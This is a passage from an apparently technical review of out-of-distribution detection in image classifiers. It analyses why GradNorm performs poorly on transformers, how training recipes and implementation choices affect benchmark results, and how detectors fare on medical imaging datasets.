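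Oddly, GradNorm improved by 20 points on ImageNet when the images were corrupted. Corruption may have reduced the feature norms or the model's confidence more for OOD images than for ID images. Lee and colleagues report only the combined score, so their experiment does not show which factor changed.

### Does layer normalisation weaken GradNorm?

Many transformers normalise the feature vector just before the classifier, which could remove the variation in feature size that GradNorm relies on. None of these benchmarks tests that explanation, but part of it is easy to check from the formula.

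Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation s, then applies a learned scale γ and shift β to each entry:

yᵢ = γᵢ (xᵢ − x̄) / s + βᵢ.

If every learned scale γ is 1 and every learned shift β is 0, the squares of the d entries sum to d. Every image then has the same L2 norm, which is about 27.7 for the 768 features of ViT-B/16. GradNorm uses the L1 norm, which can still vary, from about 39 if only two entries, of opposite sign, are nonzero to 768 if all entries are 1 or −1. The feature factor therefore measures how evenly the activity is spread over the features rather than how strongly an image activates the network, and there is no obvious reason why activity should be more evenly spread for familiar images. The learned values of γ and β loosen the constraint somewhat.

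Swin transformers differ again because they average the normalised vectors of many image regions. Vectors that point in different directions partly cancel, so the average is longer when an image's regions look alike than when they vary. This could give some uniform OOD images a large feature factor, though nobody seems to have measured whether this happens.

Losing the feature factor would not be enough to explain GradNorm's poor results in CORE, because the output factor V would remain. V slightly outperformed the maximum softmax probability on the ResNetv2-101 used by Igoe and colleagues. In CORE, however, GradNorm scored well below the maximum softmax probability, at 51.8 versus 79.9 on ViT-B/16 and 39.3 versus 85.0 on Swin-B.

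V itself might be part of the problem when there are many classes. Suppose a network gives one of 1,000 classes a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly over the others. Only the top class has a probability above 1/1,000, so V = 2(0.9 − 0.001) = 1.798. For a second image, the network spreads 0.95 evenly over 20 classes and the rest evenly over the other 980, so V = 2(0.95 − 0.02) = 1.86. V would therefore rank the second image as more familiar, although its largest probability is only 0.0475. This could matter for networks trained with label smoothing, which leaves a little probability on every wrong class.

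The other benchmark results are also evidence against layer normalisation being the main cause. GradNorm did badly on WideResNet, whose features come straight from a ReLU activation, and better on ViT-Tiny and Swin-T, whose standard designs include a final layer normalisation. Yang and colleagues blame layer normalisation for ASH's failure on transformers, because ASH assumes that only a few features are active, but they do not apply this argument to GradNorm. Reporting U and V separately on their two ImageNet transformers would show which factor failed, and would require only a forward pass.

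### Same architecture, different weights

The training recipe may matter as much as the architecture. In one test by Lee and colleagues, GradNorm had an AUROC of 57.44 on an ImageNet ResNet-50, with mixed images from Places and SUN as the OOD data. In CORE, also with an ImageNet ResNet-50, it scored 82.2 on Places and 87.5 on SUN, an average of 84.9.

The maximum softmax probability also differed, but in the opposite direction, scoring 84.26 on the mixture and averaging 79.6 in CORE. This suggests that the two papers used differently trained versions of ResNet-50, since a bug in GradNorm would not change the softmax score. If so, the training recipe alone moved GradNorm from a useful detector to one not far above chance. A claim that GradNorm works "on ResNet-50" would then need to name the trained weights.

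Other comparisons suggest that GradNorm's results are easy to reproduce once the network is fixed. Yang and colleagues used one of OpenOOD's ResNet-18 checkpoints for CIFAR-100. Their results average 68.9 over OpenOOD's near-OOD datasets and 70.0 over its far-OOD datasets. Zhang and colleagues report 70.13 and 69.14, averaged over three networks.

The WideResNet experiments allow an even closer comparison, because CORE and the corruption study used the same type of publicly available checkpoint, trained with an augmentation method called AugMix. The table gives average AUROCs over the five clean OOD datasets that both papers used.

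| Score | CORE | Corruption study |
|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | 43.3 | 43.6 |
| Energy | 76.8 | 76.8 |
| KNN | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| MDS++ | 82.7 | 75.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 83.2 | 70.0 |

The papers report almost identical results for GradNorm and energy, so they very probably used the same network and images. Their results differ by 3 to 13 points for the feature scores, which require further choices, such as which training images to store, how to regularise the covariance matrix and where to take the features. GradNorm's results are more reproducible, but here they are consistently below chance. Because the author groups overlap, they may also have used the same GradNorm code.

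Papers are less consistent in how they classify the methods than in these numbers. Yang and colleagues call GradNorm a hybrid of features and logits, and Lee and colleagues list it as gradient-based. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) puts it among the logit-based methods. All three labels have some basis, but someone who averages results by family would reach a different verdict on "gradient methods" with each classification.

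Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier define GradNorm as the original paper does, but their formula for the Mahalanobis score is presumably missing a minus sign. It takes the largest distance over the classes, while their text describes the negative distance to the nearest class. Yang and colleagues describe MDS++ as the version with normalised features but mistakenly cite the paper that introduced the relative Mahalanobis distance. Anyone reimplementing the baselines from these papers should check the formulas against the original methods.

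### Medical images

The benchmarks above use everyday photographs, textures and digits. The ranking could be different for medical images, because scans from one procedure look much alike and the tasks usually have few classes.

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod and colleagues, 2025) tests 24 post-hoc detectors on 14 medical datasets. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's summary, methods that work on natural images often failed on medical ones, and feature scores beat scores based on the predicted probabilities in most settings. Gutbrod and colleagues attribute this to the lower variety of the images and the smaller number of classes. However, the principal-component residual and ViM, which are also feature-based, gave inconsistent results despite their success on natural images.

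Changes in image appearance were easier to detect than new classes. In a clinic, a scan from a new machine may look different but show a disease the classifier was trained to recognize. Whether a detector should flag that scan depends on how accurate the classifier is on such scans. A detector can score well on changes in appearance and still be poor at finding unknown diseases.

The summary does not give separate results for gradient scores, so it is evidence that features work better than output probabilities, but not that they work better than gradients. GradNorm may also do poorly on medical images, since it did worst in OpenOOD on CIFAR-10, the dataset with the fewest classes. But CIFAR-10 photographs are a poor substitute for scans, and only a direct comparison on the medical datasets could show whether GradNorm fails there too.

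Feature scores may not help in medicine either. Bungert and colleagues (2023) compared methods for detecting wrong predictions on skin photographs, chest X-rays, microscope images and CT scans of lung nodules. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, none of the advanced methods consistently beat the maximum softmax probability, and the results varied with the dataset and the kind of shift. These results do not contradict *OpenMIBOOD*, because detecting wrong predictions is a broader task than detecting OOD inputs. However, a hospital would usually need to detect both.
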